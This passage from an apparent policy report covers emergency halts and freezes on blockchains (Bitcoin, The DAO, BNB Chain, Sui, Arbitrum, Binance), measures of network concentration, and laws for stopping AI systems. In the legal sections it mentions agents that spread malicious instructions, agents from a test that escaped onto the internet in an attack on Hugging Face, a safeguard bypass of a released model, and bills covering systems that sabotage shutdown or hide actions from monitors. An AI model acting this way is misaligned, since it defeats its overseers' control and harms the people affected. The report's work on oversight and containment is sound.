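The larger the majority of computing power behind the good chain, the sooner it catches up with the bad one. Bitcoin's miners produce about six blocks an hour, so a bad chain with a five-hour head start is about 30 blocks ahead. If 60% of the computing power then moves to the good chain, that chain gains 1.2 blocks an hour and catches up in 25 hours. With 80%, it gains 3.6 blocks an hour and catches up in about eight hours.

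The good chain overtook the bad one about fifteen hours after the bad block, according to Learn Bitcoin. Because this was a soft fork, computers running the old software then switched to the good chain automatically, and the false coins disappeared. An honest payment made during those hours survived only if it also entered the good chain.

Ethereum's case in 2016 was more divisive because Ethereum itself had worked correctly. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and took 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money until late July, so others had more than a month to debate the matter.

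A week after the theft, Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, asked the community about a soft fork that would have kept the money locked. Developers dropped the idea after learning that attackers could use it to overload miners without paying fees, and prepared a hard fork instead. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that no single entity, including the Ethereum Foundation, which funds Ethereum's development, could decide whether to fork. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87% were in favour at the last count of an informal vote of ether holders.

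On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether, including money that friendly hackers had taken for safekeeping, into a contract from which the fund's investors could reclaim it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of miners were on the new chain. Unlike Bitcoin's miners, they did not discard any blocks, because the software reassigned the money without changing other people's transactions.

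Some people kept running the old software. Their chain became known as Ethereum Classic, and the attacker still had the stolen ether on it. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now had coins on both chains.

### Halting everything

In October 2022 an attacker used forged proofs to get 2 million BNB tokens, worth about $570 million, from BNB Chain's bridge, a program for moving assets between chains. BNB Chain has close links to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, whose chief executive at the time, Changpeng Zhao, announced that "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend" the chain (Fortune, 2022).

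BNB Chain (2022) later described contacting the validators one by one. The 26 active validators were in different time zones, which delayed the halt. CoinDesk (2022) reported Zhao's estimate that the attacker got away with about $100 million, so the halt apparently contained more than 80% of the money.

The chain resumed the next morning with software that fixed the bug and blocked the attacker's accounts, as *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022) describes. BNB Chain also promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen funds, although the new software had already frozen whatever was in those accounts.

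Berachain's halt on 3 November 2025 shows that restarting a chain may require people besides its validators. Attackers had used a flaw in Balancer, a trading application, to take about $128 million across several chains. Berachain's own exchange used a copy of Balancer's code, and CoinDesk (2025) reported that about $12 million was at risk there.

Berachain's validators had new software by the next day, but the chain would stay down until the companies that connect applications to it had also upgraded, according to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025). The Berachain Foundation also wanted to check the services that supply prices for liquidations, which are forced sales of borrowers' collateral. Restarting with wrong prices could have triggered unwarranted liquidations. The halt was not solely responsible for the foundation's recovery of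 $12.8 million, because a friendly hacker also helped, according to Miller's *Berachain Foundation Recovers $12.8 Million After Security Exploit* (2025).

Cosmos Hub stopped for more than 24 hours in September 2026 because of an attack on Neutron, a smaller chain connected to it. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that the attacker bought $20,199 of Neutron's tokens, enough to pass a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover" that handed over control of two applications. Initial losses were $9.5 million. Neutron's own pause trapped about $5 million, and the Cosmos Hub halt secured another $2.2 million but interrupted service for everyone on that chain.

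The attacker could work within the voting system because token votes, which can authorise a rescue, can also authorise a theft if the tokens are cheap and few honest holders vote.

A halt can also come too late to save much of the money. Initia stopped its chain on 23 October 2026, after an attacker created unbacked tokens and moved about $2.6 million in assets to Ethereum. Stone (2026) points out in *Initia Halts Its Blockchain After a $2.6M Minting Exploit* that the halt also locked in holders who had done nothing wrong.

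### Blocking only the thief

Sui's validators stopped transactions much more selectively in May 2025. Thieves had taken about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. They moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before the validators began rejecting transactions from the thieves' two addresses, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. This froze the other $162 million, while everyone else could keep using the chain. On Sui, validators with just over a third of the stake can block a transaction by refusing to sign it.

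The validators froze the money without a formal vote. Returning it was harder, because moving funds on Sui normally requires the owner's signature. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) explains how the validators got around this:

1. Cetus asked for a vote, and the foundation organised one. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, excluding the foundation's own.
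2. The proposal would pass if more than half the stake voted yes or no, and yes beat no.
3. If it passed, new software would let a chosen address act as the thieves' addresses for two transactions, both specified in advance.
4. The money would go to a wallet with six keys, of which any four could move it. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec would hold two keys each, so no organisation could act alone.

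Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended after two days. Under the rules, yes votes from 26% of the stake would have been enough to move funds without the account holder's signature, if 51% of the stake had taken part.

Arbitrum, a chain built on top of Ethereum, gives emergency powers to a council of 12. In April 2026, after thieves stole at least $293 million from the finance application Kelp, the council seized 30,766 ether (about $71 million) that the thieves held on Arbitrum. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that nine members voted yes, the number Arbitrum requires for emergency action. The council had consulted law enforcement and debated for hours before acting.

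| Case | At stake | Action and timing | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | 184 billion false bitcoins | New chain prevailed after about 15 hours | Miners with over half the computing power | False coins erased |
| Ethereum, 2016 | About $60m | Money reassigned after 33 days | No fixed number; about 85% of miners switched | Investors could reclaim their ether on the new chain |
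| BNB Chain, 2022 | About $570m | Chain halted the same evening | The team contacted 26 active validators | About $100m escaped |
| Sui, 2025 | About $223m | Addresses blocked the same day; vote ended a week after the theft | A third of the stake to block, then a vote | $162m frozen for return |
| Berachain, 2025 | About $12m | Chain halted the same day | A third of the stake to halt, two thirds to restart | $12.8m recovered |
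| Arbitrum, 2026 | About $71m of the Kelp money | Funds seized after about three days | 9 of 12 council members | All $71m frozen |
| Cosmos Hub, 2026 | About $2.2m of the Neutron money | Chain halted for over 24 hours | A third of the stake to halt, two thirds to restart | $2.2m secured for refund |
| Initia, 2026 | No final figure | Chain halted after the theft | A third of the stake to halt, two thirds to restart | About $2.6m escaped |

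### The people outside the protocol

Software counts the validators' votes, but people have to persuade each other how to vote. Blockchain developers call these people the social layer. They include the developers who write the fix, the validators who install it, the companies that connect applications to the chain, and users who may object. In the cases above, they coordinated through forum posts, mailing lists, blogs and direct messages.

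Informal coordination also resolved an accidental split of Bitcoin in 2013, when one version of its software accepted a block that another rejected. Developers and the operators of large mining pools, which combine many miners' computing power, agreed in a chat room to return to the older version. AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), written by an investor, says they resolved the split quickly and restored confidence in Bitcoin.

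This kind of coordination has weaknesses. Somebody has to know whom to call, and that person may be asleep. A validator also has to check that the request is genuine, as does an agent that receives a stop order. The people who answer the phone gain influence that the protocol doesn't give them.

### When exchanges and token issuers decide

Thieves usually want to exchange stolen tokens for something else, so exchanges can make a stop more effective by refusing deposits, as Upbit and KuCoin did with Initia's token. The companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to stay at one dollar, can do more because they can block any address that holds their tokens.

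On 29 October 2026, an attacker took about $6.36 billion from Binance on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoin 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million of its own three minutes later, according to *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026). *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the total frozen exceeded $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. None of these freezes required a vote by validators.

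TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) put the total frozen at about $2.7 billion, or 42% of what the attacker took. Binance put it at $3 billion. The attacker had meanwhile rushed to sell stablecoins and borrow ether against them, and still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. No company can freeze those coins. Ethereum's validators could in theory reject the attacker's transactions, but many of them would have to agree, while Tether could act alone.

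The theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 illustrates how hard that agreement is to get. Ethereum did not fork again, although the theft was about 25 times as large as the one from The DAO. The DAO's attacker had been unable to withdraw the funds for weeks, but the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) warned within days that Bybit's thieves had converted some of the assets and spread them across thousands of addresses. The FBI asked private companies for help.

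Exchanges and stablecoin issuers also influence which chain survives a disagreement. After a hard fork, an exchange must decide which coin to list under the old name and whether to list the other one. Issuers have no vote on a fork, but they have a lot of influence over it, because their stablecoin then exists on both chains while they hold only one set of dollars and will presumably honour only one set of tokens. Ethereum had no large stablecoins in 2016. If validators refused a fork today, every dollar token on their chain might become worthless, along with any loans that depended on it.

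### Does a rescue prove that someone is in control?

Critics argue that if a few people can stop a chain, it was never decentralised. After the BNB halt, CoinDesk remarked that nobody is supposed to be able to "just flip an off switch" on a blockchain. BNB Chain replied in a later article that Binance was only a sponsor, and that an attacker would have to compromise eight participants to obstruct the network. But Binance's own chief executive announced the request to validators, and his announcement did not indicate that any of them had refused. Arbitrum was even easier to criticise, because nine people could seize $71 million without asking the chain's users.

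Defenders answer that this coordination is open, rare and possible to refuse, unlike an owner's switch. Griff Green, a member of Arbitrum's council, said the group had not made the decision lightly. Berachain's leader also defended its contentious halt as responsible, according to *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork*.

Ethereum Classic is the best evidence that people can refuse a hard fork. The Ethereum Foundation put its resources into the new chain, but Buterin (2016) wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation had never opposed others running the code. The dissenters kept their coins and needed no one's permission to continue. They could not have continued if an owner had switched off the old chain.

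Refusal was much less practical in the later cases. A Cosmos Hub user who disagreed with the halt could only wait for it to end. Sui's users could move their stake to a validator who shared their view, but only after the freeze was in place. The claim that rescues are rare is also getting weaker. Arbitrum's council took about three days to act in April 2026, but after the Binance theft in October it froze more assets by the next day. The council may have become better at responding to emergencies, more comfortable using its power, or both.

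So small groups can often stop a chain, as the critics say, but the defenders are right that this doesn't always make them owners. Whether it does depends on what dissenters lose by refusing to go along. In 2016, dissenters lost the support of the foundation and most miners but kept a working chain. On a chain where a third of the stake can halt everything, even a majority of validators can't keep it running under the existing rules.

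### What would carry over to agents?

The most important part of these rescues, a minority's power to stop everyone, probably doesn't transfer to networks of AI agents. A minority has this power on a blockchain because participants must agree on one shared record. Ten of the 30 validators in the earlier example can halt their chain. If ten of 30 independent gateways refuse to serve agents, the other 20 can carry on. Even if 29 refused, a harmful agent could still use the last one, and an agent acting on its own machine doesn't need a gateway.

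The shared record also makes repair possible. Sui's validators could return stolen money because ownership on Sui is an entry in a record they maintain. Emails an agent has sent, or tax files it has uploaded to a stranger, can't be taken back by changing a shared record.

Some of the preparation transfers to agent networks. Model providers, registries and large gateways could keep a current list of contacts in each time zone and a way to check that a request is genuine. They could freeze first and take longer over anything irreversible, as Sui's validators did. The DAO's waiting period did more than any vote to keep the money recoverable, which supports Perez's proposal to hold agents' transfers before they become final.

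Calls alone would often be too slow to stop a malicious instruction spreading between agents, so automatic limits would still have to hold it back while people talked.

A harmful agent that pays with stablecoins could lose access to its money in minutes if the issuer froze its wallet. That might stop it from renting more computers, but not from using those it already has. A full halt is more realistic where agents depend on a shared record, such as a marketplace that registers every trade. The record's validators could stop the trading, although the agents could still agree on deals elsewhere.

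## How can one measure whether a network is really decentralised?

A network can run on thousands of computers and still depend on two or three companies. Researchers detect this in three main ways. They count how many parties it takes to control the network, calculate how unequal the parties' shares are, or delete the largest parties from a map of the network and see what remains connected.

### Counting parties and comparing shares

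The Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's creator, is the smallest number of parties that together control more than a chosen share of something, usually half. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization* in 2017 because the usual measures of inequality don't show how many parties an attacker would need. In their example, a system depends on 1,000 exchanges and 10 miners. The exchanges are more unequal in size than the miners, but an attacker would have to take over 57 exchanges, compared with only three miners.

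The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which comes from competition economics, is the sum of the squares of each party's percentage share. It ranges from almost zero, when many parties have equal shares, to 10,000, when one party has everything. A market above 2,500 is commonly considered highly concentrated.

Suppose the agents on an open network use five model providers, with 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the activity, and run on 1,000 hosts with equal shares.

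- For the model providers, the index is 40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 2,650. The two largest have 65% of the activity, so the coefficient is 2.
- For the hosts, the index is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. The coefficient is 501, because 500 hosts have exactly half.

Half is not always the right threshold.

| Share of activity to stop | Model providers needed | Hosts needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third | 1 | 334 |
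| More than half | 2 | 501 |
| More than three quarters | 3 | 751 |
| More than 95% | 5 | 951 |

If each compromised agent compromises three others, for example, a quarantine has to cut more than two thirds of the compromised agents' contacts to stop the spread. If contacts are distributed in proportion to activity, the two largest providers together could cut slightly less than that, so a third provider would have to help.

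### The most concentrated layer

Every agent in the example needs both a model and a host. Two model providers can stop half the activity by refusing requests, however independent the hosts are. Counting only the hosts would give the wrong figure of 501 parties. Srinivasan and Lee therefore take the lowest coefficient among a system's essential parts.

People can disagree about which parts of a network are essential. In 2017 most Bitcoin users ran the same program, and so did most Ethereum users, so Srinivasan and Lee gave both networks a coefficient of 1. They accept that someone who considers a shared program harmless would get a higher number. Counting Ethereum's founder as essential would also give Ethereum a coefficient of 1.

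The useful test of whether a layer can be used to stop agents is whether they would stop working without it. ClawHub's maintainers, for example, have a lot of control over new installations of skills and very little over running agents.

It also matters how easily operators can find a substitute. If they can switch to another model provider in ten minutes, the two largest providers can stop 65% of the activity for only about ten minutes.

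### Who owns the computers?

If 600 of the 1,000 hosts rent their machines from the same cloud company, the index for hosting rises from 10 to 3,604 and the coefficient falls from 501 to 1. The same can happen with models. If the provider with 15% and one of those with 10% resell the largest provider's model, the real shares are 65%, 25% and 10%, which give an index of 4,950 and a coefficient of 1.

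The website Are We Decentralized Yet? tries to correct for this when it calculates the index for social networks. It combines mastodon.social with mastodon.online because one company runs both. It also combines all the servers run by Bluesky, a social network whose users can also keep their accounts on independent servers. If one company ran 50 equal servers that held every account, counting them separately would give an index of 200 and a coefficient of 26, instead of 10,000 and 1.

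Shared software also makes a network dependent on the software's maintainers, but it usually doesn't give them control over the network. In 2021 an update to a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, crippled the Polkadot blockchain for a time because its developers had used that compiler to build the network's software. The compiler's maintainers could break Polkadot by accident, but they had no practical way to switch it off and on.

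### Measurements of blockchains

The Polkadot case comes from *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022), a report that the security company Trail of Bits wrote for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The report estimated that Bitcoin ran on about 59,000 computers, but found that four mining pools had more than half of its computing power.

For chains whose validators vote with their stake, the report gives the smallest number of validators that together could have halted the chain in August 2021. Halting a chain usually takes a third of the stake.

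| Blockchain | Validators | Coefficient at a third of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 1,041 | 25 |
| Solana | 876 | 19 |
| Cosmos Hub | 125 | 6 |
| BNB Chain | 21 | 5 |
| Fantom | 46 | 3 |
| Polygon | 100 | 2 |

The number of validators is a poor guide to the coefficient. Polygon had nearly five times as many validators as BNB Chain, but it took fewer of them acting together to stop the network.

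BNB Chain's coefficient also depends on whether validators with the same owner are counted separately. It took seven validators to reach a third of the stake, but Binance controlled three of them, so Sultanik and colleagues counted five parties. They didn't group by owner for Ethereum's new staking system, which they gave a coefficient of 12, although according to a footnote those 12 computers belonged to four depositors.

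These figures are out of date. Ethereum replaced mining with staking in September 2022, so an earlier finding that three mining pools could control it no longer applies. Newer figures would need to cover a sensible time period. The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* calculates its coefficients from who produced the blocks in each period. Bitcoin produces only about 144 blocks a day, so a pool's luck can affect a daily figure.

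David Rosenthal makes a more basic objection in *Sybil Defense* (2023), arguing that the coefficient gives no useful information about these chains because the parties it counts are known to coordinate. That seems too strong. If four pools are enough to control Bitcoin, coordination can only reduce the number of independent decisions, so four is still a useful upper limit, though it may overstate how many people an attacker has to persuade.

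Sultanik and colleagues calculated that an attacker could reduce the share of computing power needed to take over Bitcoin to 40% by delaying messages between its computers for a few minutes.

### What happens when the largest parties disappear?

Neither the coefficient nor the index accounts for who is connected to whom. *Measuring Centralization of Online Platforms Through Size and Interconnection of Communities* (2023) points out that many small communities could together have more influence than the few largest.

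In a removal test, researchers map the connections between parties in the network, delete the largest parties from the map and measure the largest group whose members can still reach each other. That group is the most that a malicious instruction could then reach from one starting point.

Raman, Joglekar and colleagues ran such tests on Mastodon in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019), using data on 4,328 servers from 2017 and 2018.

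| Removed | Largest connected group before | Largest connected group after |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% of accounts with the most connections | 99.95% of users | 26.38% of users |
| The five hosting networks with the most servers | 92% of servers, with 96% of users | 45% of servers, with 66% of users |

Twitter was much less fragile than Mastodon at a similar age. Removing Twitter's 10% best-connected accounts left 80% of users in one connected group. When Mastodon's servers were removed one at a time, largest first, its largest connected group shrank steadily rather than collapsing. Removing whole hosting networks did more damage.

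Mastodon's servers were spread over 351 networks, but three of those networks hosted 62% of users, so the coefficient for hosting was at most 3. Amazon alone hosted more than 30% of users on 6% of the servers. Users were also concentrated on a few servers, although it isn't clear how much, because the paper's analysis puts 90.6% of users on the largest 5% of servers, while its summary puts almost half of them on 10%.

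Raman and colleagues also found real failures of this kind. Over 85% of the servers got their security certificates, which browsers need for an encrypted connection, from the free service Let's Encrypt. On 23 July 2018, 105 servers went offline together because their certificates had expired. Servers can fail together in this way even if they have different owners and hosting companies.

The test is harsh because five hosting companies would hardly ever fail at once, and if they did, server owners could move elsewhere. It is lenient when applied to an emergency stop, because the same removal would have disconnected a huge number of innocent people, and a harmful message could still have reached up to 66% of users.

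*Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), a later study of the Fediverse, tracked people who moved from Twitter to 2,879 Mastodon servers. Nearly 96% of them joined one of the largest 25% of servers, but those who had a server to themselves posted 121% more on average than people on bigger servers. An index that counts accounts therefore understates how much activity comes from the smallest servers.

*Analysis of Fediverse Diversity in terms of Decentralization* found that servers became less concentrated between September 2022 and May 2023, while software became more concentrated. Its Simpson index appears to be one minus the sum of the squared shares. If so, its results imply that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for software, weighted by active users, rose from about 8,100 to 8,700. The later value means that the largest program, Mastodon, had between 87% and 93% of active users. A bug in Mastodon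 could affect nearly everyone, but its developers can't switch it off, as Gab's use of the code showed.

### Why open standards don't prevent concentration

ActivityPub and email both let anyone run a server. Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) that open standards like these are necessary for decentralisation but can't guarantee it. The IETF community discussed the document widely, but it gives Nottingham's own view.

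He describes several ways in which control returns to a few parties:

- Running a server becomes too much work. Spam filtering has made email servers so hard to maintain that many organisations pay a large provider instead.
- Large operators decline to connect. The chat standard XMPP lets users of different services talk to each other, but many of the largest services that adopted it kept their users inside.
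- Control moves to another layer. A blockchain can spread the approval of transactions over thousands of computers while a small group still designs the rules and writes the software.
- A powerful company adds its own extensions to a standard. If the standard isn't much use without them, everyone else has to follow.

Nottingham recommends, among other steps, that standards make it easy to switch providers. This would protect honest operators from a provider that abuses its position, but it would also make stops less durable, since the operator of a harmful agent could switch just as easily. A standard that let services warn each other about operators they have refused might recover some of that durability, but it would also make a mistaken refusal much harder to escape.

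### How concentrated are agent networks?

The best measurements so far concern tools rather than agents. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anyone can run an MCP server on the internet. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 of these servers from two public registries and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. This gives an index of about 7,360, nearly three times the usual threshold for high concentration.

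That figure is less representative than it looks. Sohail took 150 servers from a commercial registry, Smithery, and only 29 from the official one, and all 56 of the Smithery servers he reached were on Smithery's own hosting platform. If they all sit behind Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, Cloudflare carried only nine of the 20 servers he reached from the official registry. For those 20, the index is 2,750 and the coefficient is 2. That is still concentrated, but about the same as the five model providers in the example. The paper also dates its measurements to June 2025, a long time ago for such a young standard.

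Cloudflare's share also needs careful interpretation, because Cloudflare often only passes traffic on to a machine that somebody else runs. It could immediately cut off a server's visitors, but the server's owner could probably restore access through another company.

Smithery has more control over the servers it hosts, because agents must get access tokens from its central login system. It could presumably cut every agent off from those servers by refusing to issue tokens. The login system also kept outsiders from checking what the servers offered. Sohail could scan only seven servers, none of them Smithery's, for malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions, and found nothing wrong. Smithery may therefore be the only one able to look for malicious tools on its platform, as well as the one that could most easily stop them.

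Data on model shares are much poorer. Platformer, for example, gave no share for Claude on Moltbook. If Anthropic handled most of OpenClaw's traffic in early 2026, as The Decoder thought likely, the coefficient for OpenClaw's models was 1.

Agents with local models are easy to leave out of such a calculation. If 30% of the agents in the example ran local models, the two largest providers would account for only 45.5% of all activity, and it would take three providers to stop more than half of it.

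### Where Moltbook's 17,000 owners came from

The figure of 17,000 people behind 1.5 million Moltbook agents comes from Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. On 31 January 2026, Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer that it had found a database key in the public website's code. Because Moltbook had not set up access rules for the database, the key let anyone read and change everything in it. One table listed just over 17,000 owners. With 1.5 million registered agents, that is about 88 agents per owner, a ratio that news outlets soon repeated.

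CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook* gave a different number, reporting that the database had exposed the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners. Both numbers could be right, since perhaps only a third of the owners had an email address on file. Wiz counted about 35,000 exposed addresses, of which 29,631 came from a separate list of people who had signed up for a future product. That leaves about 5,400, a little below CTech's figure.

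The 17,000 is a reasonable count of owner records, but few owners had anywhere near the average of 88 agents. Wiz found no limit on registrations, and one of its researchers had an agent register a million accounts. If those were among the 1.5 million, the remaining agents average about 29 per owner. Even that may be too high, because Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that registering an agent took a single request and a human verified it only afterwards, so many agents may have had no listed owner. On the other hand, one person with several X accounts might have appeared as several owners.

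The coefficient also depends on what one counts. One researcher may have owned two thirds of Moltbook's registered accounts, which would make the coefficient 1 by that measure. But suspending his million accounts would have stopped almost nothing, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 accounts that had written a post by 9 March. If one counts posts instead, the coefficient was at most ten in Exame's summer sample, and lower if some of those ten accounts shared an owner.

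### Is a low coefficient good or bad?

The coefficient measures how few parties can control the network, whatever their reasons. A low coefficient makes it easier to stop an outbreak, because two model providers can agree in one phone call, while 501 hosts probably can't agree in a week. But the same two companies could also shut out a competitor's agents, and anyone who can hack or threaten both of them gains that power too. Nottingham warns that a party whose service others can't avoid can watch and block what they do.

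The parties that can stop a network may be unable to restart it. On many blockchains, validators with a third of the stake can halt the network but can't restart it alone. The gap between stopping and restarting can be wider for agents. A cloud company can switch off an operator's machine, but it may not have the passwords and keys the agent needs to resume work. Separate coefficients for stopping and restarting would show this gap.

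Finally, a few parties may be able to stop most of the activity but still miss most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 of the example network's 100,000 agents are harmful. The two largest providers screen their customers well and serve only 100 of the harmful agents, while one of the smallest providers hardly screens anyone and serves 600 of them.

| Who refuses all requests | Harmless agents stopped | Harmful agents stopped | Coverage |
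|---|---|---|---|
| The two largest providers | 64,900 | 100 | 10% |
| The careless small provider | 9,400 | 600 | 60% |

The coefficient for harmful activity is 1, and the one party it counts would come last in an ordinary ranking. Nobody can calculate this coefficient until they know which agents are harmful. Operators of harmful agents can also choose the provider least likely to refuse them, or run a local model, so the large providers' share of ordinary activity probably overstates how much harm they could stop.

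## Who has the legal authority to order a stop?

The careless small provider in the last example could cut off 600 harmful agents, but it may prefer to keep their operators as customers. Someone else would then need the legal authority to make it act. Perez finds that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running. Laws elsewhere go further but leave most details unspecified.

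### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez looked for stops in about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Two language models from competing laboratories coded each case separately, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. There was no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for the analysis.

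When a stop seemed possible but nobody made one, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority: someone had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had a clear right to use it. For vehicles, robots and agentic systems, it was mostly technical capacity, so "possible" here includes stops that somebody could have built beforehand. A new emergency power would help in the first group but do little in the second, where there is no stop mechanism that an official could order anyone to use.

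People probably stop harmful systems more often than the 80% figure suggests, because systems stopped early are less likely to make the news. Suppose people stop half of 1,000 harmful systems, and reporters cover 10% of the stopped ones and 40% of the others. The database would contain 50 incidents with a stop and 200 without, so 80% would show no stop even though the true share was half.

The coding has limits too, because a news report may leave out how an incident ended, and two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake about it. Deciding whether a stop was possible also requires a judgement about something that didn't happen. The split between missing authority and missing capacity is therefore more useful as a guide to what to fix than as a measurement.

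### What do existing laws require?

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Korea provides for an emergency shutdown of information services, but only if an agency requests it. US state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

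The best-known provision is in the EU AI Act. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14(4)(e) will require that the people overseeing such a system can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. The company that provides the system must build in this control. Under Article 26(5), an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system it uses poses a risk must suspend that system. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

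These duties depend on a system's purpose, so a company that screened job applicants with an agent would need a way to stop it even if the agent ran on an open model. They would not cover an OpenClaw agent that sends spam, because spam is not a high-risk use under the Act. The Act also treats each system separately, so if a malicious instruction spread among agents run by 10,000 operators, each operator would have to suspend its own agent.

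### What would the US bills add?

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors' text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets out this procedure:

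1. The Department of Homeland Security makes rules that require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.
2. A company reports a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.
3. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action.
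4. The company carries out the order, preserves the model and its operating records, and notifies users as far as practicable.
5. Officials check that the company has complied.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would depend on the company to act because it would have no switch of its own. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

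The Secretary could act after unintended conduct by a system had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The Secretary could also act if a system sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor or pursued an unintended goal, even if nobody had died. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in a test, so the bill might not have covered it. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines structured testing as taking place in a controlled environment and OpenAI had lost control of the environment once the agents reached the internet.

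The bill would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The power to suspend a "use pattern" could be valuable if thousands of operators ran agents on one of these companies' models. The Secretary might order the company to refuse requests containing a known malicious instruction while it continues to serve its other customers.

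The authority to order a stop mostly does not extend to open models. A cloud company that hosted a large open model could qualify if it earned enough from the model, but a person who ran the same model at home would not. The Secretary could widen the definitions by rule, though not to cover purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. Even a wider definition would not give the model's developer a way to stop downloaded copies.

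Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 15 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It comes closer than the Kill Switch Act to addressing the problem of many operators, because an organisation could apply the guidelines to agents running on any model. But the guidelines would not give anyone the power to stop an agent that someone else operates.

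Two bills are called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and Representative Tom Kean introduced the other in the House on 24 September, ITPro reports.

Other bills focus on AI developers. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the most advanced AI development and later require federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Such laws could affect which open models are released in the future, but they could do little to recall the ones people already have.

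### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already stopped two models without relying on any of these bills. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

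On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

This stop was fast but very unselective. An American hospital with an agent on Fable 5 lost access to the model just as a foreign spy did. Checking every user's passport would have made the order more selective, but it would also have ruled out anonymous use, and a spy could still have borrowed an American's account.

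The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. If that was right, a determined attacker could have switched models. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis, so the public account relies heavily on Anthropic's version.

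Anthropic then trained a filter to block the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The filter targeted harmful requests rather than foreign people, which was much closer to the government's stated concern. The filter took time to build, so there may have been a case for a short general suspension in the meantime. But an order aimed at the bypass from the start would have given everyone a clearer test for ending the suspension.

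Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. An executive order signed a week before the directive had not created such a process.

### A duty at every point of control

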